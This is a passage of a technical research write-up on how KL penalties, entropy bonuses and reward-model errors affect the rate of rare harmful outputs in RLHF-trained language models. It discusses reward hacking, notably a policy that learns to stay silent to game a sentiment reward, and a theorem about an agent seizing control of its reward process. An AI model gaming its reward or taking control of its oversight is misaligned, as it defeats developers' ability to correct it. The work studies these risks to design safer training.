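If each of 500,000 prompts has a one-in-a-million probability of harm, the chance of at least one harmful output is 39%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this chance for up to 500,000 prompts, again using the chosen strings. All of their forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts. This assumption may fail if attackers learn what works.

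Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast using estimated harm probabilities instead of chosen strings. They used 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to predict how dangerous the worst of the rest would be, and their predictions were close. However, the random split probably left paraphrases of the same request on both sides, which made the task easier than predicting the risk of new requests.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) study only the variation between prompts. They generate artificial prompts from a precisely defined distribution and use greedy decoding, so each prompt either triggers the behaviour or doesn't. To estimate how often rare behaviour occurs, they raise a threshold in stages. If one prompt in ten passes the first threshold, a tenth of prompts similar to those pass the second, and a fifth of prompts similar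 to that second group reach the target, the estimate is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.002$. They needed as few as 200 replies from a model, and the method also works on closed models such as GPT-5.4. So far they have applied it to extremely long and repetitive output, not to harmful content, and they do not present the results as rates for real users.

Estimating how often a model will produce harmful output for real users requires realistic prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes testing a new model in realistic conversations before its release. The technical paper on the method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), compares the method's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with estimates from deliberately difficult prompts. The simulation came closer to the actual rate in six of nine categories of forbidden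 content, including all four where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 but only two of the five where it had changed less. Like any plain sampling, the simulation loses precision for very rare behaviour, as Eshra and colleagues note.

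## How a KL penalty treats meanings with many wordings

A model trained under a KL penalty can learn to express a harmful meaning even if each of its wordings is extremely rare. If every wording earns the same reward, the penalty's effect on a meaning depends only on that meaning's total probability under the reference model. The number of wordings matters when training also rewards randomness, or when the reward model scores some wordings higher than others.

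### The optimal policy

Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for answering prompt $x$ with string $y$. Training tries to maximize the average reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the policy that does this best:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

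The formula multiplies each string's reference probability by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Raising a string's reward by $\beta$ makes it about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. If we put this into the training objective, the reference model cancels:

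$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second term is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative for every other policy, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

Now suppose that all the wordings of a meaning $M$ earn the same reward, $R(M)$. They all get the same factor, and adding them up gives

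$$\pi^*(M \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(M \mid x)\, e^{R(M)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The formula does not include the number of wordings. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same formula for strategies, which are groups of outputs that solve a problem the same way.

In the running example, the reference model gives harmful compliance a probability of 0.001, spread over a million strings. Suppose a faulty reward model scores compliance $7\beta$ higher than refusal. Since $e^7$ is about 1,097, the odds of compliance against refusal go from 1 to 999 to about 1.1 to 1, and the probability of compliance rises from 0.1% to 52%. It would also rise to 52% if a single harmful string had the whole 0.001.

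The KL penalty depends on the ratio of a string's new probability to its probability under the reference model. Here every harmful string becomes about 523 times as likely, going from one in a billion to one in 1.9 million. A single string that went from 0.1% to 52% would have about the same ratio.

The same reasoning applies to desirable outputs. *SAGE* (2026) warns that training with a KL penalty reinforces rare but correct solutions too little, because training can only multiply their small reference probabilities. This is true of a solution that is rare even when all its wordings are counted together. But a million correct solutions, each with a probability of one in a billion, respond to reward as a group like one solution with a probability of 0.001.

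A meaning that is rare in total does need more reward. To bring its probability from $p_0$ up to $p$, its reward has to exceed that of the alternatives by

$$\beta \ln \frac{p\,(1-p_0)}{p_0\,(1-p)}$$

For $p_0 = 0.001$, reaching 50% takes a reward advantage of $6.9\beta$, and reaching 99% takes $11.5\beta$. If $p_0$ were one in a trillion, reaching 50% would take $27.6\beta$. This calculation doesn't show whether reference models make dangerous plans that improbable.

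Training against harm works the same way. If compliance scores $7\beta$ lower than refusal, its probability falls from 0.1% to about one in 1.1 million. It never reaches zero, because the optimal policy gives some probability to every output that the reference model could produce, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves.

A reward advantage of $7\beta$ can be very small. In *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Na, Na and colleagues (2026) trained models under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.005$ for summarization and $\beta = 0.001$ for dialogue, so $7\beta$ was 0.035 and 0.007. Differences of that size would be decisive at the optimum, though limited training may stop well short of the optimum.

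A KL penalty has the same optimum whether we apply it to each token or to the whole string, whereas temperature gave different results in the two cases. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that the divergence between two models over complete replies equals the sum of their divergences at each token, averaged over the new model's replies. In the earlier example with one refusing opener and four complying ones, an advantage of $\beta$ for complying raises compliance from 40% to 64%. It would do the same if a single complying opener had the whole 40%.

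The result depends on having only one reference model. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* shows that with several, the optimal policy starts from their weighted geometric mean, computed separately for each string. Suppose two equally weighted reference models both give harmful compliance a probability of 0.001, but each puts 99.5% of it on a different half of the million strings. Each harmful string is then much less likely under one model than the other, and the geometric means add up to only 0.00014. If both models give each refusal string the same probability, the geometric mean leaves the probability of refusal unchanged, so the disagreement over wording makes harm about seven times less likely.

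### Rewarding randomness

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for being random, and it strongly favours meanings with many wordings. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* gives the identity that connects it to the KL penalty:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi_0(y)$$

If $\pi_0$ gives every string the same probability, the last term is a constant. An entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution, which, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, serves to make a policy explore at random. Under a uniform reference, a meaning's total probability is proportional to its number of strings, $N_M$, so the optimum is

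$$\pi^*(M \mid x) \propto N_M\, e^{R(M)/\beta}$$

If refusal and compliance earn the same reward in the running example, the harm probability is 99.999%. Refusal would need a reward advantage of $11.5\beta$ to become as likely as compliance, and $18.4\beta$ to bring the harm probability back down to 0.1%. This is because the total entropy includes the entropy within each meaning. A policy that complies can earn an entropy bonus of up to $13.8\beta$ by spreading its probability over a million wordings, but one that refuses can earn at most $2.3\beta$ because it has only ten.

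Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this effect in agents that choose actions. In their simplest example, an agent has three actions, and two of them lead to the same place. With an entropy bonus and no other reward, the agent takes each action a third of the time, so it goes to that place two thirds of the time. Their remedy changes the bonus for action $a$ in state $s$ from $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ to

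$$-\log\big(\pi(a \mid s) + \eta(s,a)\big)$$

where $\eta(s,a)$ is the total probability of the other actions that lead to the same next state. The sum in brackets is a meaning probability, with next states in place of meanings. The agent now gains nothing from having two ways to reach one place, and it visits both places equally often.

To find equivalent actions, Baram and colleagues train a model to predict the agent's action from the states before and after it. Any action that is possible according to the model counts as equivalent. They tested the method in a maze of four rooms, where the goal was at the top left and the agent had several copies of the action "right". With ten copies and one action for each other direction, an entropy bonus alone would make the agent move right, away from the goal, ten times out of thirteen. They report that the corrected bonus was effective in the maze,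 on Atari games and on simulated robots.

This remedy would not work directly for a language model, where the state is the text so far. "Begin" and "start" produce different texts, so the method would treat them as different results unless a collapsing function grouped synonyms together.

Training can also combine a KL penalty with an entropy bonus. If the bonus has strength $\alpha$, the optimum becomes

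$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\; e^{r(x,y)/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

The first factor is the reference model at a whole-sequence temperature of $T = 1 + \alpha/\beta$. Even if compliance earns no extra reward, the probability of a harmful output in the running example therefore rises to 3.8% when the bonus is a quarter as strong as the penalty, as it did at $T = 1.25$, and to 91% when the two are equally strong, as it did at $T = 2$.

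### When the reward depends on the wording

Even without an entropy bonus, multiplicity matters if the reward varies between wordings. Adding up the optimal policy over the strings of a meaning now gives

$$\pi^*(M \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(M \mid x)\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, M)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

The average counts each wording of $M$ in proportion to how often the reference model uses it. Because it averages exponentials, a wording that the reward model overrates raises the average more than one underrated by the same amount lowers it. If a meaning has two equally likely wordings, one scoring $2\beta$ above their mean score and the other $2\beta$ below, the variation multiplies the meaning's weight by $(e^2 + e^{-2})/2$, or about 3.8.

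If rewards across the wordings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the factor is $e^{\sigma^2/2\beta^2}$, which is 7.4 when $\sigma = 2\beta$ and about 3,000 when $\sigma = 4\beta$. Suppose compliance and refusal have the same average reward, but only the rewards for compliance vary. A harm probability of 0.1% then rises to 0.7% when $\sigma = 2\beta$ and to 75% when $\sigma = 4\beta$. If refusals had as many wordings and their rewards varied as much, the two factors would cancel.

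Many wordings make this gain dependable. If harmful compliance had a single wording with a random error in its score, the factor would be below 1 half the time, and for $\sigma = 2\beta$ it would exceed 7.4 only 16% of the time. With a million equally likely wordings and independent errors, the factor is almost certain to be close to 7.4. Real errors are probably not independent, since a reward model that scores one confident, well-organized answer too high will tend to do the same with others. An error shared by all the wordings acts as extra reward for the meaning.

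The highest-scoring wording sets an upper limit on the effect, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. If no harmful wording scores more than $3\beta$ above a refusal, the harm probability cannot exceed 2%, however many wordings there are. For the same reason, the formula for normal distributions can overestimate the effect when $\sigma$ is much larger than $\beta$. At $\sigma = 6\beta$ it gives a factor of 66 million, but most of that comes from wordings about six standard deviations above the average score. Only about one wording in a billion scores that high, so a million wordings will almost certainly include none.

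Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found in *reWordBench* that reward models score paraphrases differently. They had a language model paraphrase the prompts and responses in RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The accuracy of a conventionally trained reward model fell by 5.0 percentage points on ordinary chat and by 11.8 points on safety questions, which test whether the model prefers a refusal when one is appropriate.

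Wu and colleagues then trained a second reward model with an extra penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently, which acts directly on the spread $\sigma$. Paraphrasing now reduced accuracy by only 1.4 points on ordinary chat and 3.9 on safety, but the drop on harder chat questions barely changed and the drop on reasoning questions grew slightly. The new model was less accurate than the conventional one on the original safety questions (78.9% compared with 84.6%). Across all the alterations they tried, such as typing errors and jailbreak prompts, it scored 73.1% on safety, slightly below the conventional model's 75.3%. They suspect its safety accuracy was lower because the training data contained no explicit safety examples.

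These figures measure how often the reward model ranks two responses correctly, not the spread in units of $\beta$, so we cannot convert them into a factor like 7.4. But they suggest that changing the wording is sometimes enough to make a reward model prefer the unsafe response.

### Rewards with extreme errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. For a heavy-tailed reward, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so there is no optimal policy.

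Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that some policies can then reach any average reward at almost no cost in KL. Suppose the reference model earns a reward of over a million once in a trillion replies. A new policy does so once in 100,000 replies and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by at least 10, because $0.00001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 10$. The KL divergence is only about

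$$0.00001 \times \ln\frac{0.00001}{10^{-12}} - 0.00001 \approx 0.00015$$

in nats, the unit of KL with natural logarithms. If the huge rewards are errors, users gain nothing from this policy.

That policy would not make harm common, since it changes only one reply in 100,000. Kwa and colleagues also think actual training is less likely to find such a policy than to increase both the reward and the KL without limit. But the proof shows that a model can have a high reward and a low KL without having become more useful.

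A language model with a length limit can produce only finitely many strings, so its reward has a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. The reward could still be close enough to heavy-tailed to cause problems, so Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores that Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model, gave to 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model. The scores were roughly normally distributed, and a normal distribution has light tails.

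They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. If $10^{100}$ strings had the same reward and probability, a policy that produced one of them 1% of the time would have a smaller KL divergence, 11.05 nats, but this is still far too large for such a small gain. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, so much higher rewards could exist elsewhere.

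If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of a reply's true quality, and that quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty enough makes the policy's true quality arbitrarily high. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent in practice, because an earlier experiment by other researchers found that quality fell when training pushed the reward too far. The errors would also not be independent if the reward model overrated harmful replies in particular.

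### What a limit on the divergence allows

Some developers adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. To see how much harm a given divergence allows, we can split it into a part for meanings and a part for wordings. As before, each string's probability is its meaning's probability times its share of that meaning, so the logarithm of the ratio splits in two. Averaging over the new policy's outputs gives

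$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_k \pi(k \mid x) \log\frac{\pi(k \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(k \mid x)} + \sum_k \pi(k \mid x)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x,k) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,k)\big)$$

The first sum is the KL divergence between the two distributions over meanings. The second is the average divergence within a meaning. Kwa and colleagues use the same identity in a proof, with levels of reward in place of meanings.

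Suppose training raises the harm probability in the running example from 0.1% to 50%. The first sum is then

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.001} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.999} \approx 2.76$$

If the policy keeps using the million harmful strings in equal proportions and doesn't change its mix of refusals, the second sum is zero and the total is 2.76 nats. If it instead settles on one of the harmful strings, the second sum is $0.5 \ln 1{,}000{,}000$, or 6.91, and the total is 9.67. A policy that varies its wording as the reference model does can therefore become harmful with a smaller KL penalty than one that repeats a single string.

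Neither sum can be negative, so the divergence between strings is always at least as large as the divergence between meanings. A limit on the divergence between strings therefore also limits the divergence between meanings, however the meanings are worded. The table gives the highest harm probability that a limit allows for two reference models, whose own harm probabilities are one in a thousand and one in a million.

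| Limit on KL, in nats | Reference model at 0.001 | Reference model at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 22% | 9.5% |
| 2.76 | 50% | 24% |
| 6.91 | 100% | 55% |

A tight limit on KL divergence protects against harmful output, but making the reference model safer lowers the worst case less than proportionally. Under a limit of 1 nat, making the reference model a thousand times less likely to produce harmful output only reduces the worst-case probability from 22% to 9.5%.

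Harmless changes of style also add to the KL. Suppose the reference model chooses evenly between "begin" and "start", and training teaches it always to write "begin". This adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Four such changes add 2.77 nats, about as much as raising the harm probability from 0.1% to 50%. Ten add 6.93 nats, slightly more than the 6.91 needed to raise it from 0.1% to 100%. A long reply can contain hundreds of choices like this, so a KL limit that allows an ordinary change of style may also allow a great deal of harm. Over a 500-token reply, 6.91 nats is only about 0.014 nats per token.

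If training uses a fixed $\beta$ instead of a limit on the KL divergence, a change of style does not leave less room for other changes, because each change adds its own penalty. But if a developer lowers $\beta$ until the benefit of a useful change of style outweighs its penalty, the penalty for a harmful change also falls. The total divergence does not show which kind of change took place, but a developer can find out by using the same judge to estimate the harm probability of the trained model and the reference model.

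### Penalties that account for similarity

The ideal penalty might be small for a change of wording and large for a change of meaning. Na and colleagues propose a step toward this. In their example, models describe a picture of a small cat. The reference model answers "cat", one trained model answers "kitten", and another answers "table". If the reference model gives both new answers a probability of zero, the KL divergence is infinite in both cases, even though "kitten" is the smaller change.

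They replace the KL divergence at each token with a version of the Wasserstein distance. It treats the change from one distribution to another as moving probability between tokens, and measures the least total cost of doing so:

$$D_W(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \min_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, C_{ij}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability moved between token $i$ and token $j$, and $C_{ij}$ is the distance between them. If "cat" is 0.2 from "kitten" and 1 from "table", moving all the probability from "cat" to "kitten" gives a total of 0.2, while moving it to "table" gives 1. Na and colleagues take the distances from the reference model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent tokens. To speed up the calculation, they add a small entropy term and ignore distant or very unlikely tokens, so training takes only 2.5% longer than with a KL penalty.

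The new penalty did somewhat better than a KL penalty in tests. Two versions of Gemma-2B, a small open model, were trained to summarize posts and hold conversations, one under each penalty, and GPT-4o compared their outputs. It preferred those from the new penalty in 60.8% of cases for summaries and 61.6% for conversations. For summaries by the larger Gemma-7B, the figure was only 53.2%. On a set of programming problems, the share solved was 8.8% with the new penalty, up from 8.3% with the KL penalty.

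It is less clear that attention to meaning caused the improvement. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, the new method scored 4.27 and the KL penalty 4.00, but another penalty that ignores similarity in meaning scored 4.26. Na and colleagues also measured how well each penalty tracked the similarity in meaning between the old and new models' replies. The correlations were weak for the new penalty (0.22 for summaries and 0.17 for conversations) and weaker for the KL penalty (0.17 and 0.02).

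They did not measure how often any of the models gave harmful replies. Their conversation data come from a collection meant to teach models to be helpful and harmless, but the judge compared replies only for helpfulness. This gap matters because the new penalty tended to be more lenient than the KL penalty. Similar tokens can also have very different consequences. "5 mg" and "50 mg" differ by a single digit, and Hoche and colleagues found in tests of sentence encoders that a measure of similarity can easily miss a changed fact. And since the penalty compares the two models one token at a time, it may still be large for a harmless change in sentence structure.

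The distance-based penalty also has a problem with rare harms. Suppose one token decides whether a model refuses or complies, and the two possible tokens are a distance $d$ apart. Raising the probability of compliance from $p_0$ to $p$ adds a penalty of $\beta d(p - p_0)$, which is almost the same whether $p_0$ is 0.001 or one in a trillion. If compliance scores more than $\beta d$ higher than refusal, the optimal policy always complies, no matter how rare compliance was in the reference model. The entropy term in Na and colleagues' version makes the switch less abrupt but does not restore the dependence on $p_0$. Under a KL penalty, compliance would need four times as large a score advantage to reach 50% if it started at one in a trillion rather than 0.001.

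*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing the reward for an outcome by the outcome's current probability, to make probabilities proportional to rewards. Without a KL penalty, this also removes the protection that the reference model provides, so a harmful outcome with a tenth of refusal's reward would end up with a probability of about 9%, even if it had started at one in a trillion. The paper adds a KL penalty for cases where the policy should stay close to a reference model.

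One could instead keep the KL divergence but charge different rates for its two parts, $\beta_M$ for changes of meaning and $\beta_W$ for changes of wording. The optimum is then

$$\pi^*(M \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(M \mid x)\, \Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, M)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta_W}\big]\Big)^{\beta_W/\beta_M}$$

When $\beta_W$ and $\beta_M$ are equal, the result is the ordinary KL penalty. A low $\beta_W$ would let a model change its style freely, while a high $\beta_M$ would keep its meanings close to those of the reference model. To use separate rates in training, developers would need a collapsing function that works on every output. They would also have to estimate how likely each meaning is under both models, which takes many samples when the meaning is rare.

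Removing the penalty on changes of wording would also be risky with an imperfect reward model. As $\beta_W$ approaches zero, the policy uses only the highest-scoring wording of each meaning, and the factor for the meaning approaches $e^{r_{\max}/\beta_M}$. If a meaning has a million wordings whose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $2\beta_M$, the best scores about $9.7\beta_M$ above the average. The factor would then be about 16,000, compared with 7.4 under the ordinary penalty.

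## Whether a reference model keeps dangerous plans improbable

People often hope that a KL penalty toward a harmless reference model will keep the trained policy harmless. The argument is that a reference model trained on human text hardly ever writes a dangerous plan, and the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, so the policy should hardly ever write one either.

The conclusion holds only if the reference model rarely produces a dangerous plan in any wording, and the limit on divergence from that model is tight compared with the total probability of all those wordings. Sampling can confirm only roughly that such plans are rare, because a plan with many steps may be far too rare to appear in any realistic number of samples.

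### A plan with twenty steps

Suppose a dangerous plan has 20 steps. After writing the earlier steps, the reference model continues with the next one with probability 0.2, and it has 100 equally likely wordings for each step. One wording of one step then has a probability of 0.002, and

$$\text{one string: } 0.002^{20} \approx 10^{-54} \qquad\qquad \text{the plan: } 0.2^{20} \approx 10^{-14}$$

The plan has $100^{20}$, or $10^{40}$, wordings, which accounts for the difference. Its probability is still only about one in 95 trillion. If a chatbot answered 2.5 billion messages a day and each reply had this chance of containing the plan, the plan would appear about once a century.

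Training can change this. A policy that always follows the plan, and varies its wording as the reference model does, has a KL divergence from the reference model of $\ln(1/10^{-14})$, or about 32 nats. A policy that always writes one particular string has a divergence of 124 nats. A developer who looked only at the probability of a single string would therefore overestimate the penalty's protection against the plan by a factor of almost four.

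With a fixed $\beta$, the plan reaches a probability of 50% when its reward exceeds that of the alternatives by $32\beta$. That is a difference of only 0.16 at the $\beta$ of 0.005 that Na and colleagues used for summarization. A limit on the divergence can still be dangerous when it is far below 32 nats, because a model that follows the plan occasionally diverges less from the reference model than one that always follows it. A limit of 10 nats allows the model to follow the plan 33% of the time, and a limit of 1 nat allows it 3.6% of the time.

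These figures are sensitive to the assumed 0.2.

| Chance of continuing at each step | Probability of the plan | KL if the policy always follows it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $10^{-26}$ | 60 nats |
| 0.2 | $10^{-14}$ | 32 nats |
| 0.5 | 1 in a million | 14 nats |
| 0.9 | 12% | 2 nats |

The chance is also unlikely to be the same at every step. A model may rarely begin a fraud, but once a text contains five steps of one, the sixth will usually follow. If the first step has a probability of 0.001 and each later step 0.9, a whole 20-step plan has a probability of about one in 7,400, and always following it takes only 9 nats. Different plans can also lead to the same harm. A million plans with a probability of $10^{-14}$ each add up to $10^{-8}$, which lowers the 32 nats to 18.

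On the other hand, training can reinforce the plan only after sampling it. If the reward comes only after the twentieth step, a training run that samples a billion outputs from the reference model has about a one in 95,000 chance of producing the plan even once. So the trained policy may never learn the plan, even if the optimal policy would follow it. But if each step earns some reward on its own, a fifth of the samples will already contain the first step, and training can make the steps more likely one after another. In practice, the protection from a low starting probability therefore depends a good deal on whether training rewards partial progress.

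### What an imitator cannot rule out

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, challenge the first premise more directly. They argue that even if the reference model imitates people whom we trust never to do a certain terrible thing, it will give that thing some probability, and more data will hardly help.

The asymmetry of KL divergence is part of the problem. Training an imitator makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{people} \,\|\, \text{imitator})$ small, which mostly ensures that the imitator gives enough probability to what people do. If the imitator gives a probability of 0.001 to something people never do, this adds only about 0.001 nats. A policy can then raise that probability to 50% with a divergence of 2.76 nats from the imitator, as in the running example, but its divergence from the people is infinite. So a policy can be close to an imitator that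 is close to the people and still be far from the people.

For their main result, Cohen and colleagues study an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction. It starts with every computer program that makes predictions and gives each a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits, so short programs count for more. It then uses data on people's actions to shift weight towards the programs that predicted them well, and predicts the next action by a weighted average of their predictions. No real computer can run this procedure exactly, but it serves as a model of a very careful learner that rules nothing out without evidence.

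Now let $E$ be an event that has never happened before, $h$ the history up to the moment it happens, and $\xi$ the imitator. The theorem states that there is a policy $\pi$ which from then on earns more than $v$, for any $v$ below the highest attainable reward, and which satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) \le \big[K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d\,\big] \ln 2$$

in nats. (Cohen and colleagues print a division by $\log 2$, but their proof leads to the multiplication.) $K$ stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, and the terms are as follows.

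- $K(U)$ is the complexity of the goal. It is very small if the goal is to add up the rewards that the agent receives.
- $K(E)$ is the complexity of the event, that is, how long a program has to be to recognize it.
- $K(v\,\xi(h))$ is the complexity of a number that tells the program when it has found a good enough policy. $\xi(h)$ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history, usually a tiny number with many digits. But $v$ is adjustable, so we can choose it to make the product a power of two. That sacrifices at most half of the attainable reward, and each further binary digit roughly halves the possible loss.
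- $d$ is a constant for the remaining code, which searches through possible policies and contains a few "if" statements.

The proof builds a double for every program in the mixture. The double behaves exactly like the original until $E$ happens, and from then on it searches for a policy with a high reward and follows it. If the terms in brackets add up to $\Delta$ bits, the double is at most $\Delta$ bits longer than the original, so it starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight. Before $E$, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights. When $E$ happens, doubles hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight, and for every sequence of actions $a$

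$$\xi(a) \ge 2^{-\Delta}\, \pi(a)$$

The policy can therefore make a sequence at most $2^{\Delta}$ times as likely as the imitator does.

This bound does not grow with the length of the plan. In the twenty-step example, each further step multiplied the plan's probability by 0.2, so a forty-step plan would have had a probability of about $10^{-28}$. The idealized imitator instead revises its weights as it goes, so after a few actions that fit the doubles and little else, it assigns high probability to the rest of the plan. A policy can also imitate people faithfully until the event occurs, without adding any KL divergence, and then use its whole KL allowance.

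The amount of human data does not appear in the formula. More data only makes the simplest event yet to occur harder to describe, and it does so extraordinarily slowly. Reaching a certain number of steps is itself an unprecedented event, and some very large numbers, such as a billion billion, have short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous training sets.

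The theorem is more worrying the smaller $\Delta$ is. Cohen and colleagues describe $d$ as small but give no figure. If $\Delta$ were 46 bits, the bound would be 32 nats, the same as for the twenty-step plan. A program that can search for good policies in the real world may well need more bits than that. At 1,000 bits the bound would be 693 nats, far more than training would normally allow in a single chatbot reply. But spread over ten million tokens, for an agent that runs that long without a reset, 693 nats is only 0.00007 nats per token. The theorem therefore matters most for long-running agents, especially if developers look at the divergence per token rather than the total.

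The danger also depends on what an agent must do to get a high reward. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent clever enough to realize that it could get the maximum reward permanently by seizing control of the process that assigns it. If safe behaviour earned nearly as much, the policy in the theorem could be harmless.

Limiting a different measure of distance would not necessarily help. Total variation distance depends on how much probability moves, regardless of how unlikely an action was to begin with. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, the only actions that gain probability are those that maximize the flawed reward, even when the reference model perfectly copies the people it imitates. The penalty based on distances between tokens has a similar weakness with rare harms. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out any action that has zero probability under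 the reference model.

### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote a student's side of a conversation, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. The policy earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, depending on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated it. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, so shorter turns allowed more rewarded replies. Mixtral also served as the teacher's reference model.

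The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, but the policy either ignored it after finding a high-reward strategy or never learned anything. They then built a limit of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation into the policy itself. They trained three policies with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, but discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

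When the policy was allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. The policy also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, the policy used almost its entire allowance to move toward the same behavior, but only partly succeeded. In both cases, most of the divergence came from the first few turns, because once the conversation contained several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them.

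GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations and preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 20-nat policy in 88.7% of pairs and to the 10-nat policy in 84.7%. It also judged the original more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat policy in 96.0% of pairs and than the 10-nat policy in 71.0%. Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversation without raising the limit on total divergence, which made the ceiling on divergence per token much lower. The share of empty turns still stayed about the same for the 10-nat policies and rose for the 20-nat ones, which is the practical reason to monitor total divergence.

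Silence has only one wording, so this experiment is not evidence about multiplicity, but it does support the point about later steps. A reference model picks up a simple pattern and continues it, so treating the steps of a plan as equally unlikely can greatly overestimate the protection.

It is weaker evidence that Mixtral overestimates how often real people behave this way. Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the real conversations in such a model's training data has a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". They are probably right about ordinary conversations, but they did not count such cases in the training data, which may include worksheets with blank lines of dialogue. The policy with a divergence of 10 nats was also not always silent, so this figure doesn't directly give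 the probability of complete silence.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment leaves out the most alarming step in the theory. They expect strategies that earn nearly the maximum reward to be simple to describe, so an imitator would give them noticeable probability. Silence is also simple to describe, but not because it earns a high reward. The policy also did not wait for an unprecedented event or take control of anything.

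### Asking for help when the models disagree

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is a reference model that errs on the side of too little probability. It keeps a set $\mathcal{M}_\alpha$ of the most plausible models of the demonstrators, where a smaller $\alpha$ admits more models, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

$$\nu_\alpha(a \mid h) = \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_\alpha} \nu(a \mid h)$$

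Suppose one model gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The lower probabilities for each action are 0.6, 0.3 and 0. They add up to 0.9, and with the remaining probability of 0.1 the imitator asks a person what to do.

If the true model of the demonstrators is in the set, $\nu_\alpha$ never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do. A KL limit measured from $\nu_\alpha$ is then at least as strict as one measured from the demonstrators, and anything they would never do stays impossible. The true model stays in the set with high probability if $\alpha$ is small enough and the original candidates included it. An earlier result shows that the imitator asks for help less and less. If $p_t$ is the probability that it asks at time $t$, the sum of $p_t^3$ over all time is finite.

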